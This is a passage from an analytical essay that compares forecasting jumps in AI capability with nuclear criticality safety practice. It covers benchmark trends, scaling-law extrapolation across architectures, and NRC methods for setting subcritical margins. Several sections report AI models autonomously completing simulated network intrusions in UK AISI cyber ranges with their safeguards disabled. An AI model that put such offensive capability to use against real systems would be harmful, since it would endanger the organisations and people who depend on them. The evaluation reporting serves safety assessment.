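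The estimated speed-up depends on where the trend line is taken to bend. Anthropic's figures show progress 1.86 times as fast as before if the line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Individual scores are also uncertain. On Epoch's public index, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the whole 5.8-point departure. Anthropic uses additional tests, and its intervals may be narrower.

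The departure from the trend is clearer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar with its own tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos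 Preview completed all of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer measure its limit well. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

METR's measure of general software work is less useful for judging how large the jump was. Its time horizon is the length of task, again in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) stresses how imprecise these figures are. For Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the range is 11 times the bottom. If time horizons double every four months or so, the interval covers more than a year of progress, and a jump equal to several months of progress could go undetected.

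The problem is worse for stronger models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two analysts nevertheless tried to predict what METR would find for Mythos Preview.

- Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared time horizons with general capability scores for 19 models and predicted 16 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6.
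- A statistics blog used Anthropic's index instead. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* gives 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7, or 2.6 hours if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time. The blog's prediction for Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours.

Both methods had fitted earlier models almost perfectly, but one prediction was two and a half times the other. METR's result made some readers think the jump was smaller than the 40.3-hour figure implied. A later post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, points out that METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index score came from the version it launched in April. In any case, METR couldn't have confirmed a 40-hour figure with its tasks.

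Neither analyst had forecast the jump itself. They started from Mythos Preview's scores on other tests, which existed only after Anthropic had trained it. AISI's two published trends, which could have served as forecasts, were both too low, though AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction".

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI also gives models simulated company networks to break into, called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Full successes rose from none to three while the average number of steps rose by a little over a third, much as we would expect from the ten-step arithmetic.

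AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. A gain of this size can occur between versions with the same name, so a developer who tests one version and then continues training can miss it.

AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that building it took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find.

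OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's article report that its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show how the public version would do against a company defending itself, but there was still a very large difference between models released within months of each other.

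Graded tests help to show how much of that difference comes from all-or-nothing marking. The security company Irregular ran several and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model tries to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests a model on whole attacks, from planning to completion.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
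|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already do part of this work, so the ability wasn't entirely new. The metric exaggerated the jump, but the improvement was real, because success rates at least doubled on every graded test except the elite challenges, which neither model could solve. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

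Successful runs kept getting faster and cheaper after the success rate had reached its maximum. By Constantin's figures, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two models would seem equally dangerous if they were compared only by success rate.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's preliminary evaluation results were too strong to rule out Critical, its highest threshold for cyber ability. Critical covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. The warning was useful to the people who had to prepare for the release, but OpenAI based it on tests of Astra itself, so it was an early measurement of the new model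 and not a forecast from weaker ones.

AISI had designed Zero Energy and had been tracking the trend in cyber ability for at least a year, but it did not expect this result. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt, and added, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

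## Carrying results over to a new material or a new architecture

The models that surprised AISI were successors of models it had already tested. A developer with a new architecture has less relevant evidence, because the earlier results come from a different kind of network. Criticality engineers face the same problem whenever a plant plans to use a fuel or vessel that nobody has tested, and they have an established method for deciding whether old measurements apply to the new case.

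### When a calculation can stand in for an experiment

Engineers can't run a critical experiment for every tank and shipping container, so they usually calculate k with a computer program. The program needs cross sections, which express how likely a neutron of a given energy is to scatter off a nucleus, be absorbed by it or split it. Small errors in the cross sections cause errors in the calculated k.

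Analysts therefore test the program on benchmark experiments, which are well-documented assemblies that experimenters brought to critical. The program should calculate a multiplication factor of 1 for each assembly. If it gives 0.995, it is 0.005 too low for that assembly. *A Re-Introduction to "Anomalies of Criticality"* (Clayton, Durst and colleagues, 2009) recalls that experimenters ran critical experiments partly to correct the programs and their cross sections.

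Analysts choose benchmarks that resemble the planned operation in material, shape and neutron energy. The range the benchmarks span is the program's area of applicability. Analysts use the errors observed on the benchmarks to set the margin for operations within that range. An operation outside it requires more benchmarks, or a good physical argument and a wider margin.

Suppose a program is never off by more than 0.005 on thirty benchmarks, all of them dilute solutions in which slow neutrons cause nearly every fission. Plant operators then want to store a barely damp powder, in which faster neutrons cause many of the fissions. The benchmarks hardly tested the cross sections for those neutrons, so they give little assurance that the program will be accurate for the powder.

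Calculations of critical mass were not always accurate enough to carry results over to a new material. Paxton, a physicist at Los Alamos, writes in *Correlations of Experimental and Theoretical Critical Data* (1961) that some engineers still remembered when a calculated critical mass was typically wrong by a factor of two unless the analyst had a similar experiment to correct it with. Paxton wanted realistic inputs, a convincing method and enough checks against experiment to show a pattern in the errors. Some of the best evidence for calculation came from George Safonov, who had calculated the critical sizes of many simple mixtures before most of the experiments were done. For one large group of mixtures, the calculations and the later experiments differed by at most 20 percent.

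Theory also affects how far engineers can extend a set of measurements. Paxton plotted the same data on cylinders in two ways. One graph compared each cylinder's critical volume with a sphere's, and Paxton saw no way to extend it to very tall or very flat shapes. The other used a quantity that should be the same for every shape under simple neutron theory. It was nearly constant, so Paxton had some confidence in extending that graph to extreme shapes. Paxton was "less comfortable" with patterns that had no clear explanation, even when the data fitted them closely.

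Most AI scaling laws are largely unexplained patterns. Researchers have proposed reasons why loss follows a power law, but developers can't yet use theory to predict the exponent or irreducible loss of a new architecture.

Paxton also noted that experiments can cover mixtures of two ingredients fairly thoroughly, but that each extra ingredient multiplies the work. If ten experiments cover one ratio, two ratios need a hundred and three need a thousand. Engineers therefore depend most on calculation for complicated mixtures, where they have the fewest experiments to check it against. AI developers face the same problem when they vary architecture, data and training method together, and they have no program that calculates the result.

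### Anomalies of criticality

Even experienced engineers can be wrong about which change makes an assembly safer. Duane Clayton, who managed a critical-experiments laboratory in Washington State, began collecting such cases for publication in the 1970s. In *Anomalies of Criticality* (1974), he warned that a "naive extrapolation of existing data" could have serious consequences. According to Clayton and colleagues, the collection drew on more than ten thousand experiments worldwide.

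In some cases, a trend reverses. As many as three concentrations of fuel can have the same critical volume, so that volume can fall, rise and fall again as the concentration changes. Water entering a store of separate containers can also raise k and then lower it, because a little water slows the neutrons passing between containers, while a lot of water absorbs them.

Adding a neutron absorber can also reverse a usual result. Clayton and colleagues describe fuel rods in water at the spacing most favourable to a chain reaction. Pushing the rods closer together normally makes them safer, because less water remains between them to slow the neutrons. If the water contains a lot of boron, which absorbs neutrons, pushing the rods together can make them less safe, because it also removes boron from between them.

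At high concentrations, plutonium nitrate solution needs more boron to be safe than a simple mixture of plutonium and water with the same plutonium concentration, even though the nitrogen in the nitrate absorbs some neutrons. Nitrate takes up more room than plain plutonium, which leaves less water in each litre, and boron works less well with less hydrogen around it. The anomaly disappears if engineers compare the two mixtures at the same ratio of hydrogen to plutonium, so concentration was the wrong variable for carrying the result over.

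In *Anomalies of Nuclear Criticality, Revision 6*, Clayton and colleagues (2010) say that every anomaly can be explained once someone has found it, and that we should expect anomalies because isotopes differ so much in how they interact with neutrons. The underlying physics still held where the rules of thumb failed, and a program with good cross sections can often reveal an anomaly before anyone builds the equipment. But some calculations for fuel pins in water gave such an odd result that Clayton and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had found a new anomaly or a failure of the programs.

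### The B Reactor

An effect can also go unnoticed at a small scale and be decisive at a large one. The B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, was the first full-scale plutonium reactor. The Nuclear Museum's *B Reactor* gives its design power as 250 million watts, more than a million times that of Fermi's first pile. A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started up between the two.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the start-up. Two weeks of fuel loading and measurements revealed no problems. On September 27, 1944, the reactor ran smoothly from just after midnight until about three in the morning. It produced more power than any earlier chain reaction, though only a fraction of its design power. Then it gradually shut down. Hours later it restarted on its own, ran for a while and shut down again.

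The cause was xenon-135, an isotope that forms as a result of fission and absorbs neutrons extremely well. It built up while the reactor ran and decayed once the reactor stopped, which let the reaction start again. John Wheeler, a physicist on the project, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the timing pointed to one nucleus decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. He looked on a wall chart for a pair with the right lifetimes and found iodine and xenon.

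Wheeler had warned beforehand that xenon or something like it might poison the reaction, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. But engineers can't work out from a general warning how much allowance to make. They couldn't get a figure from the loading measurements either, because those were taken at very low power, when there was almost no xenon to measure.

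Loading more fuel overcame the xenon. The reactor had room for the extra fuel because its builder, the chemical company DuPont, had made it larger than the physicists thought necessary. According to an engineer's account published by the Nuclear Museum, the original design had 1,500 fuel assemblies and would probably have fallen short of its intended power. DuPont raised the number to 2,004 just before the shielding blocks left for Hanford. Atomic Archive reports that some scientists complained of excessive caution. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, the DuPont manager Crawford Greenewalt says the extra capacity "saved us", and the narrator gives most of the credit to the engineer George Graves. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work.

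The B Reactor is a good and often cited argument for generous margins, because its margin worked against a problem that nobody had sized it for. However, the surprise lowered k, so the reaction died away by itself and the physicists had time to look for the cause. The spare capacity was a means of raising k, and would have been useless, or worse, if the surprise had raised k too. AI developers have a similar reserve. If a new model disappoints them, they can add computing power or data, but neither helps if the model is more capable than they expected.

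### Small models that need a great deal of tuning

Developers train small versions of different architectures to compare them without using much compute. Lourie and colleagues, whose scaling law for tiny models depended on trying hundreds of combinations of settings, studied why such comparisons often go wrong.

The researchers fitted the law to models of at most 34 million parameters, and it emerged gradually as they tried more combinations at each size. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less, and how the researchers counted parameters, which people in the field often argue about, made little difference.

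Small models need so much tuning because few combinations work well on them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations would therefore miss that range 72 percent of the time with the smaller model and 27 percent with the larger.

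Poor tuning can make a forecast too high or too low. If only the smallest models are badly tuned, performance appears to improve too steeply with size, and the forecast overstates what a very large model will do. If models of every size are badly tuned, the forecast understates what the architecture can achieve with better settings. Underestimation is the worse error for a developer trying to stay below a dangerous level of ability, and it is more likely with an unfamiliar architecture that nobody has learned to tune.

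People can be wrong about this for years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, an old and simple training algorithm. Researchers long believed it was inherently worse than a newer one, Adam, for training transformers, but a later study found that the gap almost vanished with the right settings.

### Two designs and an assumption about the final loss

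Lourie and colleagues then used their method on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. The original 2017 design put them after each main step (post-norm). Another group moved them before each step in 2018 (pre-norm) to make training more stable. In a 2019 study, researchers preferred pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. Theoretical work in 2020 persuaded most researchers to use pre-norm.

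The new comparison used models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters and tested 128 to 512 combinations of settings for each design and size. One training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million, so the whole comparison took about as much compute as four or five runs at a billion parameters.

Pre-norm did better across the sizes tested. It was also easier to tune, and at larger sizes more of its combinations gave results close to the best. Many post-norm runs still settled at a worse loss.

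Predictions for much larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross at some size beyond those tested, after which post-norm has the lower loss.

A small difference can decide which design performs better. Suppose design X has an irreducible loss of 1.72 and an extra loss of 1.28 at the smallest size tested, while the figures for design Y are 1.70 and 1.40. For both designs, the extra loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

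| Size | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 times | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| 100 times | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 times | 1.88 | 1.875 |

Y overtakes X at about 400 times the smallest size. If X's irreducible loss were also 1.70 and its extra loss 1.30, X would still start at 3.00, and its loss at ten times the size would be 2.35 instead of 2.36, but Y would never overtake it. A researcher with models of only the two smaller sizes would have to measure loss to within 0.01 to distinguish these cases.

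Lourie and colleagues recommend pre-norm because it scaled better where they had data and gave less trouble at every stage. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a design, although the comparison was not a blind test, since they knew which design the field had settled on. A developer worried about danger has the harder task of predicting how capable a model will become at a size well beyond the data, and that prediction still depends on the assumption about irreducible loss.

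Their procedure is nevertheless the closest thing in AI to checking a criticality program against benchmarks. They tested whether they had tuned thoroughly, whether tuning got easier with size, whether loss still tracked ability, and whether the fitted law predicted a size they had left out. A failed check could show a developer that the old results don't apply. Passing all four gives some confidence about somewhat larger models trained on the same data. But AI developers have results only from smaller models, whereas criticality analysts can compare a program with experiments on both sides of a planned operation.

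### An advantage that grows with scale

The change from recurrent networks to transformers shows how misleading it can be to compare architectures in small experiments. A recurrent network processes text in order and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can directly access any earlier part of the text. The most successful recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), was standard before 2017.

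Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss still within the experiment. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at the scale of large training runs in 2017, so someone who had measured 7.9 and assumed it was constant would have underestimated it about tenfold.

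This happened because the two designs' scaling laws have different exponents, so every increase in scale widens the gap. Yi Tay and co-authors had compared ten architectures in 2022 and found that the best one at one scale was not always the best at another.

Other improvements depend much less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer without several improvements introduced since 2017, including better normalization. It was less efficient than the modern version by about the same factor at every scale they tested. Small experiments can therefore predict the benefit of many adjustments to a familiar design. However, multiplying the separately measured gains overestimated the total improvement over the LSTM, predicting 21.7 times when the actual figure was 7.9.

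An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. They attribute 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a correction to a scaling law, two changes whose benefits grow with computing power.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and co-authors concluded from fairly small experiments that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models and relatively little for extra data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement partly to details that matter most in small models, such as whether to count the parameters that represent individual words. Lourie and colleagues note that developers who followed the earlier rule trained their models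 on too little text. The two rules give similar results within the range that Kaplan and co-authors tested but diverge outside it.

Gundlach and colleagues' larger figures are uncertain. They fitted their curves to runs starting at 10<sup>16</sup> operations and extended them more than a millionfold, to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, the scale of notable models in 2023. A modest error in either exponent would change the result considerably. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. That is a serious possibility, given how many settings Lourie and colleagues had to try on models of this size. But separate studies put the transformer's advantage at 20 to 60 times at the scale of 2017 training runs, not far below Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain most of the gap at that scale.

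An important new architecture may therefore look unremarkable in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of a method that makes small models worse and large ones better, though they give no example. A company could test such a design, see no advantage and drop it, and others would then take the results as evidence that it was harmless.

### New data and new training methods

A developer can leave the range that earlier experiments cover without changing the architecture, by changing the training data. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model, with the training data held constant, because models with equal loss have similar abilities only when they are trained on the same data.

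It is also hard to use loss to tell which of two datasets is better, because loss measures how well a model predicts one particular text, and a model tends to do best on text like its own training data. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran no experiments on data. They cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, while a newer, carefully filtered one brought a gain of about ten times. Other research suggests that careful data selection can change the form of the scaling law, so that loss falls exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power law.

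Training a larger model can also require different data. A small experiment can train on just the best text available, but a very large training run may need so much text that the developer has to include worse material. The large model then differs from the small ones in training data as well as size.

Changes after pretraining are even harder to carry over. The scaling law for pretraining has no term for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning might itself bring larger gains at larger scales, but their study stops at 2023 and doesn't test this.

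A criticality analyst would treat an old tank with a new moderator as a new case and look for benchmarks that include that moderator. By the same reasoning, a familiar transformer trained with a new method is a new case. AI developers change their data and training methods with almost every model, so they can rarely apply old results under the conditions that produced them.

### A paradigm that needs little computing power

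All these comparisons involve designs that improve gradually as developers spend more on them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, expects the most dangerous AI to come from a different kind of system. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that large language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one basic brain design, which evolution had not shaped for any of them. He reasons that since the brain works, some algorithm with these abilities must exist, and researchers could find it.

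Byrnes guesses that such a system could reach human level with about a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations if we take GPT-4 as the standard. One gaming graphics card might be enough for the training. The new approach would look unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people, because most of the difficulty lies in making it work at all. Byrnes estimates that the remaining progress would take between zero and 30 person-years of work and no more than two years, and it might even happen within a single training run.

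If Byrnes is right, scaling laws fitted to transformers can't be used to predict what such a system could do. The system would also be difficult to test because it would keep learning, so it could fail a test of some dangerous skill and work out how to do it a week later. The largest problem for the comparison with criticality is that a small experiment would no longer be safe just because it was small. Fermi's early piles couldn't go critical because too many neutrons escaped. A small AI experiment is harmless only if the architecture needs a lot of computing to become dangerous, and nobody knows in advance whether a new one does.

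Byrnes offers this largely as a personal judgement and gives little support for the figure for computing power. Part of the argument also looks dated. Byrnes expected language models to remain useful tools, much like search engines, rather than become independent researchers, but the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Language models may therefore go much further than Byrnes expected, or find the new approach themselves. Neither possibility rules out a more efficient approach.

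The most detailed reply to the post argues that a weak and inefficient version of any new approach would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, and it would first become useful on a very large computing cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply estimates that systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's, which would leave room for tests along the way.

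Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* point out that several recent architectures, including updated recurrent networks, match transformers without clearly beating them. They take this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Another commenter replies that these architectures may share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach, in which case their performance is little evidence about a different approach.

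One commenter estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. This makes Byrnes's scenario look more feasible because small groups can begin to experiment at that scale, although the commenter doesn't think this alone makes human-level AI likely within ten years.

At the 2025 price, Byrnes's 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would cost about $13,000. Even if going from human level to far beyond it took 300 times as many operations, it would cost about $4 million, which many companies could afford. So the gradual progress that the reply expects would give developers intermediate systems to measure, but they would have to choose to stop and measure them. They would also have to fit a new curve from those systems alone, because they could not take the exponent from an earlier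 architecture.

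## How criticality margins are calculated

Results can be wrong when applied to a new case, so engineers keep a plant's calculated k below 1 by a margin. Part of the margin corrects for an error that analysts have measured, and part covers their uncertainty about that error. The rest, usually the largest part, allows for mistakes that nobody has thought of. The argument from critical mass to capability thresholds also assumes that a margin can cover the error in an estimate.

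ANSI/ANS-8.1, the general American standard for criticality safety outside reactors, requires a plant to show that a process will stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions before starting or changing it. The American Nuclear Society's *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017) details how analysts should check the computer programs they use to show this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, has published guides to the arithmetic.

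### The formula

The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025) explains how to set the highest calculated k that a plant may allow.

upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin − allowance for gaps in the tests

The bias is the average k that the program calculates for a set of benchmark experiments, minus their true k of about 1. A negative bias lowers the limit, because it means that the program makes assemblies look further from critical than they are.

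A positive bias would raise the limit, but analysts normally count it as zero. In one of the NRC's examples, a program gave an average of 1.003 for 81 experiments with plutonium solutions. Crediting the extra 0.003 would have allowed the plant to operate closer to critical because of an unexplained error in the program. The NRC has generally refused such credit, though according to its guide, underestimating a negative bias creates the same danger.

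### A worked example

Another of the NRC's examples uses 52 experiments with solutions of highly enriched uranium. The program's results ranged from 0.990 to 1.024, and both extremes came from the same series of three experiments. The average, weighted toward the more precise experiments, was 0.99666, so the bias was −0.00334.

To find the uncertainty, the analysts took the square root of the sum of the squares of two numbers, the scatter of the results (0.00374) and the typical uncertainty of a single result (0.00411). This gave 0.00555, which they multiplied by a tolerance factor of 2.055 to get 0.01141. The factor gives 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of comparable results would lie above the resulting limit.

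The example stops there, but the table extends it with an administrative margin of 0.05. This value is only illustrative, because plants that handle highly enriched uranium have usually needed a larger margin.

| Term | Amount | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | | 1.000 |
| Bias | −0.00334 | 0.997 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.01141 | 0.985 |
| Administrative margin (assumed) | −0.05 | 0.935 |
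| Allowance for gaps (none assumed) | 0 | 0.935 |

Analysts compare this limit with the k they calculate for each condition in the plant. Under the NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001), they first add twice the calculation's statistical uncertainty to each k. If that uncertainty is 0.001, a tank's calculated k of 0.931 becomes 0.933, which passes, while 0.934 becomes 0.936, which fails.

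The administrative margin makes up 77 percent of the distance between 0.935 and 1, and the measured bias only 5 percent. Modern programs often have even smaller biases. Dranga and Masala's *Validation of KENO V.a* reports biases below 0.002 for most of the systems checked with the newer of two nuclear data sets.

More experiments reduce the uncertainty, but with diminishing returns. The tolerance factor is 2.911 for ten experiments, 2.065 for 50 and 1.807 for 275. With the same scatter as in the example, ten experiments would give an uncertainty of 0.016 and 275 would give 0.010. Experiments that use the same fuel or equipment can share the same errors, so they reduce the uncertainty less than the same number of independent experiments would. None of the main methods in the NRC's 2025 guide corrects for this, so they can understate the uncertainty.

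The tolerance factor assumes that the results follow a normal distribution, or at least that unusually low results are no more common than they would be in a normal distribution. If analysts can't defend that assumption, they can rank the results and use one of the lowest. They need at least 59 experiments to be 95 percent confident that 95 percent of comparable results lie above the lowest one. Thirty experiments give only 78.5 percent confidence, and analysts then customarily subtract a further 0.02. The NRC's guide traces these customary amounts to two earlier publications, neither of which gave a reason for them.

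### Going beyond the tested cases

An average may not show a bias that changes with the material or the neutron energy. The NRC's largest example has 180 experiments with uranium-233, an artificial isotope. Their weighted average bias was only −0.0006, but the results fell as the energy of the neutrons causing fission rose. Analysts fitted a line to this trend to estimate the bias at three energies, measured in electronvolts (eV).

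| Neutron energy | Bias counted | Uncertainty | Total to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 eV | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 eV | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 50 eV | −0.027 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The experiments stopped at about 10 eV, so the last row depends on the trend continuing in a straight line. Its uncertainty is only slightly larger than that of the other rows because the formula assumes the same thing. If the trend bends beyond 10 eV, the true bias could be much larger, and the formula doesn't account for this. Analysts therefore need a separate allowance when they extrapolate beyond the area of applicability. The NRC's 2001 guide treats even an extrapolation of 5 to 10 percent as large enough to need extra margin.

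Analysts can also score how closely each experiment resembles the planned operation by comparing how errors in the nuclear data would affect k in both. A perfect match scores 1. NRC reviewers take a score of at least 0.95 as evidence of very high similarity, and don't accept a score below 0.90 as evidence of high similarity. The NRC has recommended this method for cases with few benchmarks, so that designers can set a large enough margin.

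Sometimes no suitable experiment contains a material that the plant relies on. The 2025 guide's example is a panel heavily loaded with boron. Physicists know boron's neutron absorption to within 2 percent. An analyst could change the amount of boron in the model by 10 percent, five times that uncertainty, and subtract the resulting change in k. The guide describes the factor of five as "purely arbitrary" and easy to defend.

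### The customary 0.05

The administrative margin covers errors that the benchmarks didn't reveal, such as a program fault that affects the plant's tanks but none of the experiments. The NRC told its reviewers in *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) that, for plants handling low-enriched uranium, it had generally accepted a margin of 0.05 without a detailed technical justification. It later added this guidance to its standard plan for reviewing fuel plants.

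The rule that k must stay below 0.95 in spent fuel storage has an obscure origin. An engineer posting as wjmc searched the NRC's records for its history and reported the results in *Criticality Safety Margin*, a thread on an engineering forum. Documents from 1962 used a limit of 0.90, and by 1968 companies were proposing 0.95, but the engineer found no explanation for either figure.

A plant can use 0.05 only if its validation meets accepted guidelines and includes enough similar experiments, and its processes are of a familiar kind. New fissile materials, unusual moderators and technologies new to the industry fall outside the custom. Companies often want a smaller margin because it lets them store or process more material. The NRC's 2006 guidance lists evidence that could support one:

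- modelling assumptions that reliably make the calculated k too high;
- benchmarks nearly identical to the planned operation;
- a validation much more thorough than the guidelines require;
- a k that is unusually insensitive to errors in the data;
- evidence of subcriticality that doesn't depend on the calculation;
- use of the smaller margin only for abnormal conditions that are unlikely to occur.

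Reviewers should not accept a margin below 0.02, whatever the evidence. The NRC bases this minimum on experience. Physicists generally don't know the relevant nuclear data to better than 1 or 2 percent, and faults found in criticality programs have changed k by about the same amount.

The NRC also does not accept a statistical argument alone as justification for the margin. Some companies calculated the limit by two statistical methods and argued that their margin was adequate because it was at least as large as the difference between the two results. Both methods start from the same benchmarks, so they can both miss the same error. The guidance leaves the decision to the reviewer's judgement.

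Los Alamos has tried to calculate more of the administrative margin. Its Whisper software assigns 0.005 to undetected errors in the program and estimates a further amount from the uncertainty in the nuclear data. The analyst still has to choose the part that depends on the plant. When the 2025 guide appeared, the NRC had not thoroughly reviewed the method for general use at the plants it licenses.

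Some criticality specialists object to any fixed margin. On the thread that wjmc started, an engineer with over 30 years in the field wrote that one assembly may be unsafe at a k of 0.90 and another completely safe above 0.98. Tom McLaughlin of Los Alamos, who chaired the committee responsible for the criticality standards, pointed out that the standards don't prescribe a margin in k. He called writing one into regulations the "easy way out" and worried that people would apply it where it wasn't enough.

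These objections are fair, and nobody can derive the exact figure of 0.05, but experience supports a margin of roughly that size. It is at least two and a half times the size of the program errors that the NRC cites. Analysts also commonly assume the most dangerous concentration of a solution, or ignore steel that would absorb neutrons. The NRC estimates that such assumptions generally add at least several percent to the calculated k, so the real distance from critical is often greater than the formula gives.

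### Why equal steps in k are not equally safe

A margin of 0.05 in k corresponds to different amounts of material in different systems. A simplified formula for a bare sphere is

k = K / (1 + c/r²)

K is the value k would have in an infinitely large body, r is the radius, and c is a constant for the material. A sphere with a k of 0.95 contains about 80 percent of the critical mass if K is 1.5, but only about 33 percent if K is 1.05. With the same margin in k, the mass would therefore have to grow by about 25 percent to become critical in the first material and to about three times its size in the second.

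A change in something other than mass can also cause an accident. The NRC gives the example of a vessel of uranium oxide powder that is subcritical when dry but goes critical if water gets in. Its k may be far below 1 when dry, yet one leak could cause an accident. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1, but no arrangement of the two will have a k above 1. The NRC therefore distinguishes the margin of subcriticality, measured in k, from the margin of safety, measured in whatever could change in the plant.

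Margins of safety are often easier to picture than values of k. DOE (1999) gives reviewers a model statement for a batch process: the system stays subcritical if a worker puts in two batches by mistake, and it would take four batches fully surrounded by water to make it critical. A supervisor can judge from this how many mistakes the process can tolerate, but couldn't from a k of 0.93.

### Double contingency and safe equipment

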